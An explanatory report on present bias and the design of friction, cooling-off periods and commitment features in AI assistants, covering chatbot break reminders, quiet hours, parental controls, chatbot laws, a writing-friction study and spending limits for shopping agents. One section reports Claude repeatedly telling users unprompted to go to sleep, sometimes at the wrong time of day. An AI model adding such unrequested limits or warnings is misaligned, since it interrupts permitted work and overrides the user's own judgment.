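# Friction, cooling-off periods and commitment features in AI assistants

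## Present bias and the tools that answer it

Friction, cooling-off periods and commitment features slow people down, or stop them, when they ask for something they had earlier decided against. Friction is effort, delay or an extra step that someone deliberately adds before an action that stays available. A cooling-off period is a fixed wait between asking for something and getting it. A commitment feature is an arrangement a person makes now that restricts or penalizes what they can do later. Banks, gyms, casinos and employers used such tools long before AI assistants existed.

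A user who has been going to bed too late might ask an assistant at noon to keep them off it after 11 p.m., then ask at midnight for another hour, and mean it both times. The assistant could continue, ask whether they are sure, make them wait twenty minutes, or refuse until morning. Its designers have to choose one of these responses in advance.

### The beta-delta model

Economists call the pattern present bias: giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so that a plan made in advance is reversed when its moment comes. The worry is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates likened the soul to a charioteer with one noble horse and one unruly one, as Ericson and Laibson recount in *Intertemporal Choice* (2018). The formula is younger. Phelps and Pollak wrote it down in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and in the 1990s the economist David Laibson applied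 it to one person at different moments:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is the pleasure or discomfort a person feels in period t, and Uₜ is the total they try to maximize when they choose in that period. Delta (δ) represents ordinary impatience and is a number just below 1 that compounds with every period of waiting. Beta (β) represents present bias. It lies between 0 and 1 and applies only once, to everything after the present. When β is 1, there is no bias. Delta hardly matters between one night and the next morning, so the rest of this section sets it to 1. The person then counts the present in full and multiplies everything later by β.

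Models of present bias have a second parameter because ordinary discounting can't explain a noticeable preference for today over tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, give the example of a man who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. If ordinary discounting explained that difference, it would compound over 365 days, and he would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a day one year off. Nobody is like that, so the preference has to come from something special about today.

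The weights apply to when a person feels the effects of a choice, which may not be when they pay. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a buyer usually gives up some later consumption, no matter when the shop charges the card. In this model, charging the buyer immediately therefore does little to make the purchase hurt at that moment.

### One evening in numbers

Suppose an hour with the assistant at midnight brings the user 6 units of benefit at the time and 10 units of harm the next day, through tiredness and poor work. Their β is 0.5.

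At noon, both the pleasure and the cost of continuing lie ahead, so β shrinks both. Continuing is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2, and the user plans to stop at eleven. At midnight, the pleasure is immediate, so β shrinks only the cost. Continuing is now worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, and the user continues. They have learned nothing new and their tastes are the same, so their choice changes only because the timing has.

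More generally, this user will continue at midnight whenever the hour is worth more than 5, but at noon they would approve only if it were worth more than 10. With a β of 0.5, they therefore act against their noon judgment whenever the hour is worth between 5 and 10. Ericson and Laibson report an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, using real work tasks, that estimated β at about 0.8. At that value the range narrows to between 8 and 10, and the user would not continue for an hour worth 6.

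Suppose a fiddly step at midnight reduces the value of the hour from 6 to 4 through effort and irritation. The user still weighs tomorrow's downside at 5, so staying up is now worth 4 − 5 = −1, and they go to bed. The irritation has to be immediate, though. The user halves anything that arrives tomorrow, so a penalty of 2 delayed until then counts as only 1, and 6 − 5 − 1 = 0 leaves them undecided.

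A delay instead moves the pleasure of the hour into the future too, which returns the user to the noon calculation: 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. Ericson and Laibson list how long the wait must be as an open question ("How soon is 'now'?"). One experiment, described in the Columbia University lecture notes *Time Preferences*, suggests it can be short, at least for thirst. When thirsty subjects could have juice at once or twice as much in 5 minutes, 60 percent took it at once. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30 percent took the earlier, smaller drink.

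When a delay ends, the hour is immediate again and the user again values it at +1, so the delay has its effect when the user asks. A user who foresees giving in at 12:20 values the whole plan at −2 and doesn't start the clock, and one who expects to say no at 12:20 has no reason to start it. But a user who starts it to keep the option open, and is still awake when it runs out, goes to bed even later.

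Suppose that on another night the hour is worth 14, because the user is finally getting somewhere with a job application due in the morning. The noon user, knowing this, would agree to the hour (14 − 10 = +4). With the nuisance in place, the midnight user still goes ahead (14 − 2 − 5 = +7), and the evening's net benefit is 2 after subtracting the burden of the extra step (14 − 10 − 2 = +2). With a hard block, the user can't have the hour at all and loses the benefit of 4.

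### Who sees it coming

Whether a user asks for help beforehand depends on how they expect to behave. Economists use β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β a person believes they will have later. A sophisticated user's β̂ equals their true β, so they foresee their midnight weakness exactly. A naive user's β̂ is 1, so they expect to behave at midnight as they planned at noon. A partially naive user's β̂ is between the two, so they know they have a weakness but underestimate it.

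In the example, the in-between user can go wrong in two ways. With a β̂ of 0.7, they know that they favour the present, but they predict 6 − 7 = −1 for tonight, conclude that they will manage, and set no limit. With a β̂ of 0.55, they foresee trouble (6 − 5.5 = +0.5) and arrange a small nuisance of 0.75, which they expect to be enough. At midnight, however, staying on is still worth 6 − 0.75 − 5 = +0.25 to them, so they put up with the nuisance and stay on, worse off than if they had arranged nothing. Schilbach (2020) lists both failures in his MIT lectures *Psychology and Economics*: the naive person may not want a device that would help, or may want one that doesn't.

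In the Augenblick and Rabin experiment that estimated β near 0.8, β̂ was close to 1, meaning that people had the bias but were barely aware of it. Ericson and Laibson also cite work by Fedyk in which participants forecast other people's procrastination much more accurately than their own. Behavior that looks like sophistication can have another explanation. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks when the large one is cheaper may be rationing themselves, but O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that they may equally well believe each time that they won't want many.

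Knowing about your own present bias doesn't always help. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin separate activities whose unpleasant part comes first, such as writing a paper, from those whose reward comes first, such as seeing a film. Self-knowledge helps with the paper, because a person who knows they will put it off again tomorrow has more reason to start today. It can hurt when the reward comes first. Suppose our user, who counts later rewards at half their value, allows themselves one late night this week, worth 6 on Thursday, 10 on Friday and 18 on Saturday. On Friday they will give in, since 10 now beats half of 18. A naive user doesn't foresee this, so they pass up Thursday to wait for Saturday and end up with Friday's 10. A sophisticated user expects to give in on Friday, so they take Thursday's 6, which beats half of 10. Because they know about their weakness but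 have no means of doing anything about it, they end up with 4 less than the naive user.

A commitment gives people a way to counter present bias. The standard definition, from *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), is an arrangement that makes some of a person's future choices harder, perhaps impossible, and whose main aim is to help them keep to their own plans. Booking a flight in advance also limits what a traveller can do later, but it usually doesn't count as a commitment under this definition because most people book early for other reasons.

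A hard commitment is one that a person can't break, or can break only by losing money or access. A soft commitment takes only a click or some discomfort to break. Bryan and colleagues contrast a savings account that forfeits interest after a missed instalment with an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". They observe that soft commitments seem to be more common, and that economic theory explains very little about why they would work at all. The label, for example, doesn't change any payoff. In the midnight example, a soft commitment helps only if overriding it feels like a loss of at least 1.

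### Why so few people ask to be bound

The market for tools that help people restrict their own future choices is small, though it should be large if present bias is widespread. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) names web-blocking software and deleting a distracting app from his iPad as ways to do this. The usual example is stickK, a website where people sign commitment contracts with themselves. Two economists founded it with a student they had recruited.

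*Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) tries to explain why people with present bias often don't commit themselves, using a model of a person who has to do a task once. The effort it takes varies from day to day and averages $20, roughly an hour's wage, and the person learns each day's figure only when that day comes. The person has a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.7 and can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day. The model favours commitment as much as possible by assuming that the person is fully aware of their own bias and that the contract costs almost nothing. Even so, when each day of delay adds $5 and the daily effort has a standard deviation of about $11.55, the person prefers not to commit. Being able to wait for an easy day is worth more to them than protection from their own procrastination, even though a year's delay would cost $1,825.

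Laibson then makes the model more realistic. With a β̂ of 0.85, people want the contract in a narrower range of cases, and with a β̂ of 1, nobody wants it. If setting up the contract costs $5 in fees and bother, even sophisticated people want it only when the effort hardly varies or varies enormously. When β̂ is 0.85 and the contract also has a price, $3.53 is enough to eliminate demand where the effort hardly varies. Laibson concludes that the demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case".

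All three reasons show up in the midnight example. Let one night in four be a night worth 14 and the rest ordinary, and let the user decide at noon whether to block the assistant for tonight. The block saves them 4 three times in four and costs them 4 the fourth time, an average gain of 2. That gain lies in the future, so at noon it counts as 1. If setting the block takes effort worth more than 1, effort they have to make now and so feel in full, they won't bother. If good nights outnumbered ordinary ones, they would refuse the block even for nothing. And the user with a β̂ of 0.7, who expects to stop unaided on ordinary nights, sees in the block only the good nights it would spoil. (A setting that lasts for months spreads the effort over many evenings, and the section on choosing a mechanism compares the options over ten of them.)

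The result is less certain to apply to late nights than to chores. One reason for the low demand for commitment in Laibson's model is that sophisticated people don't lose much by procrastinating. That holds for unpleasant tasks, but O'Donoghue and Rabin found in their 1999 paper that when rewards are immediate, a small bias can do severe harm only to sophisticated people, through the kind of unravelling that turned Saturday's 18 into Thursday's 6. So people who foresee their own late nights may have more to gain from a block than people who foresee their own procrastination. Laibson himself leaves open how many real situations would make commitment attractive, and he expects that free or nearly free versions may find takers. A limit that a user can set by typing one sentence to an assistant would be one such version. The section on gym contracts covers who takes up commitments in practice.

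### Four mechanisms, two questions

Apart from granting the midnight request, an assistant's designer has four main ways to answer it: a confirmation prompt, a delay, a limit the user set beforehand, and a default that applies unless the user opts out. For each, it helps to ask who imposed it and what the user must do or give up to go ahead anyway.

| Mechanism | Who usually imposes it | Cost of going ahead anyway |
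|---|---|---|
| Confirmation prompt | The provider | A click and a moment's thought, every time |
| Delay | The provider, a regulator or the user | The wait, which also moves the pleasure out of the present |
| User-set limit | The user, in advance | Anything from a click to a loss of money; under a hard block, no price is enough |
| Default with an opt-out | The provider or an employer | Finding and changing a setting, once |

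Only the user-set limit is always a commitment. A twenty-minute wait at midnight is a commitment if the user asked for it in advance, and friction if the company switched it on for everybody, including nurses who work nights. But naive users, who don't know they are present-biased, never ask for a limit, so a tool that somebody else imposes may be the only kind that reaches them. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes how such people may still come under restrictions by joining an organisation because its members have done well there.

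How much a mechanism can do depends on the burden it puts on going ahead. A prompt that adds a burden of 0.5 changes nothing on a night when the temptation to continue outweighs the reasons to stop by 1. An opt-out has a different weakness, because it takes effort only once and leaves the user unrestricted every night after. Sorting tools by their purpose hides these differences. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) puts timeouts, waiting periods and limits on access under one heading, "saving me from myself". It also includes the line under ChatGPT's input box that advises users to check its answers, which they can ignore without effort. The paper proposes a classification and tests no effects, so it doesn't show which of these tools would get a user to bed.

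### Whose judgement counts

The example assumes that every "loss" should be judged from the user's point of view at noon, which gives full weight to the hour and the morning after. O'Donoghue and Rabin defend this standard, which they call long-run utility and which judges outcomes as if β were 1, but they acknowledge that economists have no agreed standard. Bryan and colleagues say more bluntly that treating the long-run preferences as the correct ones "is just an assumption", and a hard one to test. Ericson and Laibson avoid the word "bias" for the wider family of such preferences because it prejudges the behaviour as a mistake.

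The best objection to commitment features is that a user who wants to break a commitment may know something they didn't know when they made it. Bryan and colleagues imagine Rachel, who is about to set off on a ten-mile run and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. She finds out how hard the run is that day only after she starts. When she signed, she was relying on her memory of earlier runs, and memories of pain fade. If she is right to want to walk, the contract has made her worse off.

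This matters because a change of mind looks the same from outside whatever caused it. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did when they got a surprise chance to choose again on the day. Present bias could explain the shift, but Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that people without any bias could produce it too. Suppose someone prefers the healthy snack by 5 points on one day in five, and the unhealthy snack by 1 point on the other four. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be, so the healthy snack is the better choice on average. When the day comes, they will switch to the unhealthy snack four times in five.

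In a second example, Strack and Taubinsky describe a person who plans to do half of a job in the first of two periods and on average does 45 percent. Depending on what one assumes the person learned in the meantime, these figures imply a β of 0.15, an extreme present bias, or of 8.17, an extreme preference for the future. Strack and Taubinsky are less pessimistic in the version they published in 2026, where they conclude that researchers can identify the bias if they can price the options in something whose value to the person stays the same between the two dates, such as money far in the future.

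Having more information doesn't guarantee better judgment, either. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy*, an essay on people who want help sticking to a decision to leave a partner, grants that the later self has more information but doubts that they weigh it well, because fresh longing is much more vivid than the old reasons for leaving. A user at midnight may likewise know more than they did earlier and still weigh it badly. The assistant receives the same request whether the hour is worth 6 or 14, and the user may not be sure which it is. A nuisance of 2 can deter the user when the hour is worth 6 and let them continue when it is worth 14, without anyone having to find out the value, whereas a hard block stops them in both cases.

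## Break reminders and quiet hours in chatbots

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have features for people who want help to stop chatting. Users can click past nearly all of these features and continue. The exception is a schedule that parents can set on a teenager's ChatGPT account, which locks the teenager out until the quiet hours end.

OpenAI's break reminder came first, announced on August 4, 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. During a long session, a box appears with the words "Just checking in" and a question about whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label mentions stopping. OpenAI decides when the box appears and promised to keep adjusting the timing. It didn't announce an interval, as Entrepreneur pointed out in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, and people had to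 select "Keep chatting" to continue. The reminder is therefore a confirmation prompt imposed by the provider.

Anthropic released break reminders and quiet hours for Claude on July 9, 2026, together with Reflect, a dashboard that summarizes how a person has been using Claude. Users choose how much daily use of Claude triggers a break reminder, and can then stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it, according to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*. Engadget's *How To use Claude's Reflect dashboard* lists choices of 15, 30 or 45 minutes, or a few hours. For quiet hours, users pick days of the week and a start and end time. If they open Claude during those hours, they see a reminder that they set the time aside, and can click "Continue" to use Claude anyway. In *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), Anthropic described both features as "reminders of your own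 preferences".

| Feature | Who sets it | When it takes effect | How the user gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | OpenAI | During a long session | Clicks "Keep chatting" |
| Claude break reminder | The user | After a chosen amount of time in a day | Snoozes or dismisses it |
| Claude quiet hours | The user | On opening Claude in the chosen hours | Clicks "Continue" |
| ChatGPT study hours | A teenager or a parent | On starting a new chat in the chosen hours | Works in a project or a custom GPT, which the setting doesn't cover |
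| ChatGPT quiet hours | A parent | Throughout the chosen hours | Unlinks the two accounts, and the parent gets a notice |

### What "Continue" can do at midnight

A reminder based on minutes of use does little for the person in the earlier example, who wants to stop using the assistant by 11 p.m. If they open ChatGPT at 11:40, the session is only 20 minutes long at midnight. If they ask Claude for a reminder after 45 minutes of use a day, it may well appear before lunch. Quiet hours suit this person better because they are set by time of day. However, Anthropic says people see the quiet-hours screen when they open Claude. If it appears only then, someone who has been typing since 10 p.m. will miss it.

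Claude's quiet hours are a soft commitment, so in the midnight example they work only if clicking "Continue" feels like a loss of at least 1. The click takes almost no effort, so that feeling must come from the screen's message. Dismissing a reminder that you chose these hours yourself may feel worse than dismissing a company's question about whether you would like a break, but how much worse would have to be measured. Neither company's announcement includes figures on how many people stop when they see a reminder. The closest evidence in this report is on phone limits that people can dismiss, which the section on screen time covers.

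A user who gets tired of the screen can also remove it by deselecting the day in the settings, and Anthropic's instructions mention no wait before the change applies. This removes the screen on that day every week, whereas clicking "Continue" bypasses it for one night. A user can do either in seconds, while tempted. Delayed loosening, under which a limit relaxes only after a wait, would stop users from removing the screen immediately but still let them click through when they need to, such as the night before a job application is due.

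Users can't easily get around break reminders and quiet hours by switching devices, because settings made on the web or in the desktop app also apply on the phone. They can still switch to another company's assistant, which no single provider can prevent.

To choose a sensible limit, people need to know how much they use Claude, and its users had to estimate this from memory. When Engadget tried the dashboard, its "Time spent" tab showed only "coming soon". Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, told Engadget that the company had no internal system for measuring time spent on Claude when it began work on the dashboard. Someone who believes they use Claude for half an hour a day, but actually uses it for three hours, might set the reminder at 45 minutes. It would then interrupt them early every day, in the middle of work they didn't intend to stop, and they would get used to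 dismissing it.

Naive users, who expect to stop on their own, are the least likely to use any of these features. Both of Claude's controls are off until the user sets them. The monthly recap in the dashboard, which links to them, is available by default to eligible users who have Claude's memory feature on, but Anthropic generates a recap only when a person goes to the page, and a naive user has no particular reason to do that. ChatGPT's reminder reaches naive users without any setup, but it isn't based on any information about when they wanted to stop.

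### Hours that a parent sets

OpenAI introduced the stricter kind of quiet hours on September 29, 2025, in *Introducing parental controls*. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent schedules one or more periods when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, quiet hours are off until a parent turns them on. Parents can change some other controls by asking ChatGPT and clicking "Allow", but they must change quiet hours in the settings. The teenager can't change quiet hours while the accounts are linked.

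Teenagers can, however, escape the block by unlinking the accounts whenever they like. The parent then gets a notice and loses control of the settings. The prospect of what happens at home afterwards will seriously deter some teenagers and have no effect on others.

A restriction a parent imposes isn't a commitment in the sense this report uses, because somebody else made the decision. It can become one if the teenager asks for it. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, so a sixteen-year-old who keeps losing sleep could invite a parent and ask them to block ChatGPT from 11 p.m. The teenager would then have chosen the restriction in advance and given control of it to someone who would probably be asleep at midnight. OpenAI removes the parental controls once it identifies the account holder as 18 or older, and Claude's settings offer adults nothing comparable.

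In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also changed its defaults for teenagers. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, published on July 16, promised them more frequent break reminders in long sessions but again didn't specify an interval. On August 18, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company said it would automatically place users in a separate teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Adults whom the system misjudges can verify their age to leave that version. Users under 18 cannot opt out of the reminders, but they can dismiss each one with a click.

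Study hours came with the same release, but unlike the other features here, they change what the assistant does without restricting access. During the chosen times, new chats start in study mode, which guides a student through a problem with questions and steps and holds back the finished answer. A teenager who plans at four o'clock to learn some algebra, but at five would rather just have the solution, has a version of the midnight problem. Study hours withhold that solution while still offering help. They are easy to avoid, because they don't cover projects or custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose). OpenAI mentions "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation of tools like study mode, but gives no numbers. That finding is about learning with the tool and doesn't show whether students who schedule study mode keep to the schedule.

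### Advice to go to bed that nobody asked for

Two months before Anthropic released quiet hours, Claude was already telling users to go to sleep, apparently by accident. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hundreds of Reddit users had described this behavior, some of them months earlier. The messages ranged from a plain "get some rest" to longer, more personal ones, and Claude often repeated them. It told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another user said Claude tended to do this at about 8:30 in the morning, promising to pick things up again "in the morning".

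Some users found this thoughtful and others found it annoying. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called it "a bit of a character tic" and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Nobody outside the company could say for certain what caused it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought the model might be repeating phrases that go with similar situations in its training text. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, suggested hidden instructions from the developer or a side effect of the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. When a conversation has nearly reached that limit, the model may produce phrases people use to wrap up. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it unlikely that Anthropic had built the behaviour on purpose, whether for users' wellbeing or to save computing power, partly because Claude doesn't receive information about a person's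 usage.

A quiet-hours reminder looks much like a message telling the user to "get some rest", but the reminder is based on the user's earlier decision and follows a schedule the user entered. Claude gave its spontaneous advice without either, guessing at what was good for the person, and it could be wrong about the time of day by twelve hours. A nurse coming off a night shift might have welcomed the 8:30 message, but Claude would have been right only by chance.

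Wrong reminders probably also make correct ones less effective through habituation. A person who has been told to "go to sleep" over breakfast three times has good reason to ignore the same message at one in the morning. The source of the reminder may also affect how the user responds. When the assistant gives the advice in its own conversational voice, the user can argue with it, and an assistant that gives way after one reply shows that bedtime is negotiable. A separate screen with a button doesn't invite argument.

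### What lawmakers require

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to show break reminders to users they know are minors. At least every three hours during a continuing interaction, the operator must display a clear notice that tells the user to take a break and states that the chatbot isn't human. The reminders are on by default, so neither the minor nor a parent has to set them up.

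The provision requires break reminders only for users the company knows are minors, so it doesn't cover adults or users whose age the company doesn't know. An earlier draft called for telling every user that the chatbot is artificial, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the enacted law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that general notice is required only where a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, and the three-hour rule applies only to known minors.

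A bill in the US House of Representatives would go a good deal further. Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the *Addictive Design Act of 2026* in July. It would forbid companies to offer chatbots with addictive design features to US residents under 18, and its list of such features includes "maintaining a conversation for longer than two hours". It applies to generative AI systems that hold unscripted conversations, so it would cover general assistants as well as companion apps. The bill sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts a related series of events as one violation. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) instead describes the penalty as up to $5,000 for each affected minor, which could produce a very different total.

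If a fifteen-year-old starts chatting at 9 p.m. and doesn't stop, the first break notice under California's rule could come as late as midnight, and the chat could continue afterwards. Under the House bill, on its plainest reading, the company would have to end the conversation by 11 p.m. But the bill doesn't define a conversation or set a minimum gap before the next one, so the teenager could perhaps open a new chat at 11:01. If that is allowed, the two-hour limit adds only mild friction, because the teenager can continue after an interruption and one extra step.

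The plain reading is also open to dispute. The bill defines an addictive feature as one *designed* to imitate human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user on the chatbot, and gives the two-hour conversation as an example. A company might argue that a long chat about a chemistry assignment was not designed to do any of those things.

Another item on the list, storing and using personal information from previous conversations, could interfere with commitment features. An assistant can only enforce a noon request at midnight if it has stored the request. A teenager's typed "don't let me on after eleven," for example, is personal information from an earlier conversation. A menu setting might avoid the problem, and the wording about purpose might exempt the remaining cases.

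### A seller that helps its customers stop

Companies that sell access to an assistant have a reason to be sparing with tools that reduce its use. The history of ChatGPT's break reminder gives some evidence of the effect this has. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. One idea from this work was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions.

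The researchers weren't sure how hard to press OpenAI's product team for a break reminder. Three employees told reporters that some people in the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Nothing came of the idea for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. The study's findings came out in March 2025, and OpenAI announced the reminder in August.

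It's hard to separate commercial reluctance from honest doubt here. The doubt was reasonable, because people in a bad state may turn to a chatbot more, so a link between heavy use and bad outcomes doesn't show that the use caused them. But a pop-up with two buttons is easy to try even on weak evidence, and the company tried it only after the problem had become public. One would expect that delay if the feature had little support on the product side.

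OpenAI's stated aims show where its interests differ from a user's. In its August 2025 announcement, the company wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it hopes they will subscribe long term. A user who goes to bed at eleven and returns at breakfast still counts as a daily user, while one who gives up the assistant on weekdays does not. One would therefore expect providers to be fairly generous with break reminders and nightly quiet hours, but much slower to build a lock that lasts a month, even for people who ask for one.

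An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Rules like these cover what the chatbot does in the three hours between break reminders. A reminder can't do much if the chatbot spends the rest of the session giving the user reasons to stay.

### Six kinds of friction, tested on writers

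Reminders interrupt a session, but designers can also slow down each exchange within it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compares six ways of doing this to test whether friction keeps people involved in their own writing when a chatbot could do it for them. Participants had no earlier plan to stop using the chatbot or to use it less, so the experiment doesn't test self-control. It does show the drawbacks of friction for users and how they respond to it.

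Each of 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. After each paragraph they rated the workload and how strongly they felt the text was theirs, on a scale from 1 to 5. After an interview and fifty simple sums to clear their short-term memory, they tried to reproduce what they had written (recall) and to pick out their own sentences among imitations (recognition). Ownership ratings averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot, and the table gives the increase over that.

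| Friction | What the user had to put up with | Gain in ownership | Memory compared with the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asked questions | 2.25 | Better recall and recognition |
| Think Multiplier | A prompt needed 20 words or more, and the reply was about half its length | 1.92 | Better recall |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence long | 1.38 | Better recall and recognition |
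| Timer Lockout | The reply stayed visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Better recall |
| User Echo | The user drafted an answer before the chatbot gave one | 1.04 | No clear difference |
| Hold Reveal | The reply was blurred unless the user held down four keys | 1.00 | Better recall |

All six frictions raised the workload and the time taken. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and Think Multiplier more than doubled that. Every friction also took longer on average than writing without AI. Writing alone produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot). Chen and Gero didn't grade the paragraphs, so the chatbot's help may have improved them.

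Participants reacted to the same friction in opposite ways. One found that the questions from Elenchus helped them work out what to think. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted supporting facts, so the questions got in the way. Friction also gets in the midnight user's way on nights when the extra hour is worth 14. Several participants wanted to switch the friction on and off to fit the task. That makes sense for writing, but someone trying to keep to a bedtime could turn it off when tempted to stay up, and would be left with the problem they started with.

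Some participants got around the minimum prompt length within minutes. Chen and Gero knew from earlier testing that people would pad their prompts, so they had added a check for repeated sentences. One participant got past it with long strings of single letters, and another pasted the chatbot's previous replies into the next prompt. They were volunteers in an hour-long study and had little to gain from cheating. Each person used each friction for only one short task, so we can't tell from the results whether its effect would have worn off by the second week.

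Chen and Gero also considered a long lockout, which would have withheld each reply until a waiting period had passed. They took the idea from Forest, a focus app in which a virtual tree has to finish growing before a session ends. They dropped it before the experiment because a long wait seemed out of proportion to the quick exchanges of a chat and risked feeling like a punishment. They wanted people to keep using the chatbot, only more thoughtfully, and they acknowledged that such delays may be right where the aim is to get someone to disengage. A user who has asked to be off by eleven wants to disengage, and one long wait at the start of a midnight session would be much less of a burden than a wait before every reply.

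## Confirmation and spending limits when an AI agent buys

An AI agent that shops for someone can ask them to approve each order, buy without asking within limits they set earlier, or buy first and leave them time to cancel. All three designs can catch an agent that has misread its instructions. Helping a user who will soon regret a purchase they want now is harder, because the agent has understood the request correctly.

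On the first of the month, a user decides to pay no more than $100 for shoes. At eleven on a Thursday night, they see a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers for $199 and tell their agent to buy them. Suppose that placing the order brings 6 units of pleasure at once, and that missing the money later will outweigh the benefit of the shoes by 10 units. With these numbers and a β of 0.5, as in the midnight example, the purchase looks like a bad idea in advance but is worth 6 − 5 = +1 on Thursday night.

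### Approving each order

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, lets the company's personal agents, called Dots, pay with a card the user has saved. So far, only a limited group of ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it. Before each payment, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Khaama Press' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI-Powered Shopping* (2026). CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that in this first release an agent can't buy anything without that approval.

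Other assistants also leave the last step to the customer. Amazon's "Buy for Me" button orders from other shops' websites, but first takes the customer to a checkout page to confirm the address, fees and payment method, according to CBS News' *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with new "Checkout" tool*. In Google's Gemini, US customers can browse and buy Walmart products inside the chat, according to CMS's *AI shopping agents*.

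Suppose the agent has put the wrong shoes in the cart, a men's size 9. The user sees this on the approval screen, loses the pleasure of ordering, and declines. The screen helped by showing them something they didn't know. If the agent has found the right shoes, the screen shows only what they already know. Checking it takes a second and might take 0.1 in effort, so the purchase is still worth 6 − 0.1 − 5 = +0.9, and they approve it. The screen appears when they want the shoes most, and the pleasure of ordering is still immediate.

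The screen could help with the regret by reminding the user of something they had forgotten. If it mentioned that they bought a similar pair in August, they might realize that they will hardly wear these and raise their estimate of the later loss from 10 to 13. The purchase would then be worth 6 − 0.1 − 6.5 = −0.6, so they would decline. ChatGPT Wallet shows no such reminders before a payment, only details of the order itself.

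Providers have their own reason to ask for approval, since it gives them evidence if a customer complains. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin, distinguishes disputes with the bank from disputes with the platform whose agent placed the order. A user who gives their credentials to someone else, human or AI, is generally responsible to the bank for the resulting transactions, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had notice that the user had withdrawn permission. The law is less settled on disputes with the platform, where Goodwin sees the real risk. A face scan paired with the item and price is good evidence that the user authorized the order, even if they later regretted it.

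### A limit signed in advance

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules that lets an agent prove to merchants and banks what its user has allowed. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the proof a mandate, which is a digitally signed record of the user's permission. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the money receive a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either mandate can be open, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, which gives the details of one order.

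The gold sneakers come from a sample mandate in the documentation. The table lists the main conditions that the current version, 0.2, allows in an open mandate and shows how the sample uses them.

| Condition | What it controls | In the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Line items | Which products, and how many of each | One pair of the gold sneakers |
| Allowed merchants and payees | Which shops the agent may buy from and pay | One shop |
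| Amount range | The smallest and largest single payment | Up to $200 |
| Agent recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate | Not used |
| Budget | The total across repeated payments | Not used |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest day for the payment | Not used |
| Expiry | When the permission lapses | One hour after signing |

When the user plans to be away, the agent drafts the open mandates. A separate screen shows the conditions, and the user signs them with a fingerprint or similar check. AP2 requires this screen to run on software with no language model, so the agent can't misdescribe what the user is signing. Later the agent finds the sneakers, the merchant signs the cart, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant checks the cart against the user's conditions, and the companies handling the payment check the amount and the payee. If the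 sneakers now cost $210, they must reject the order, even if the agent predicts that the user would want it.

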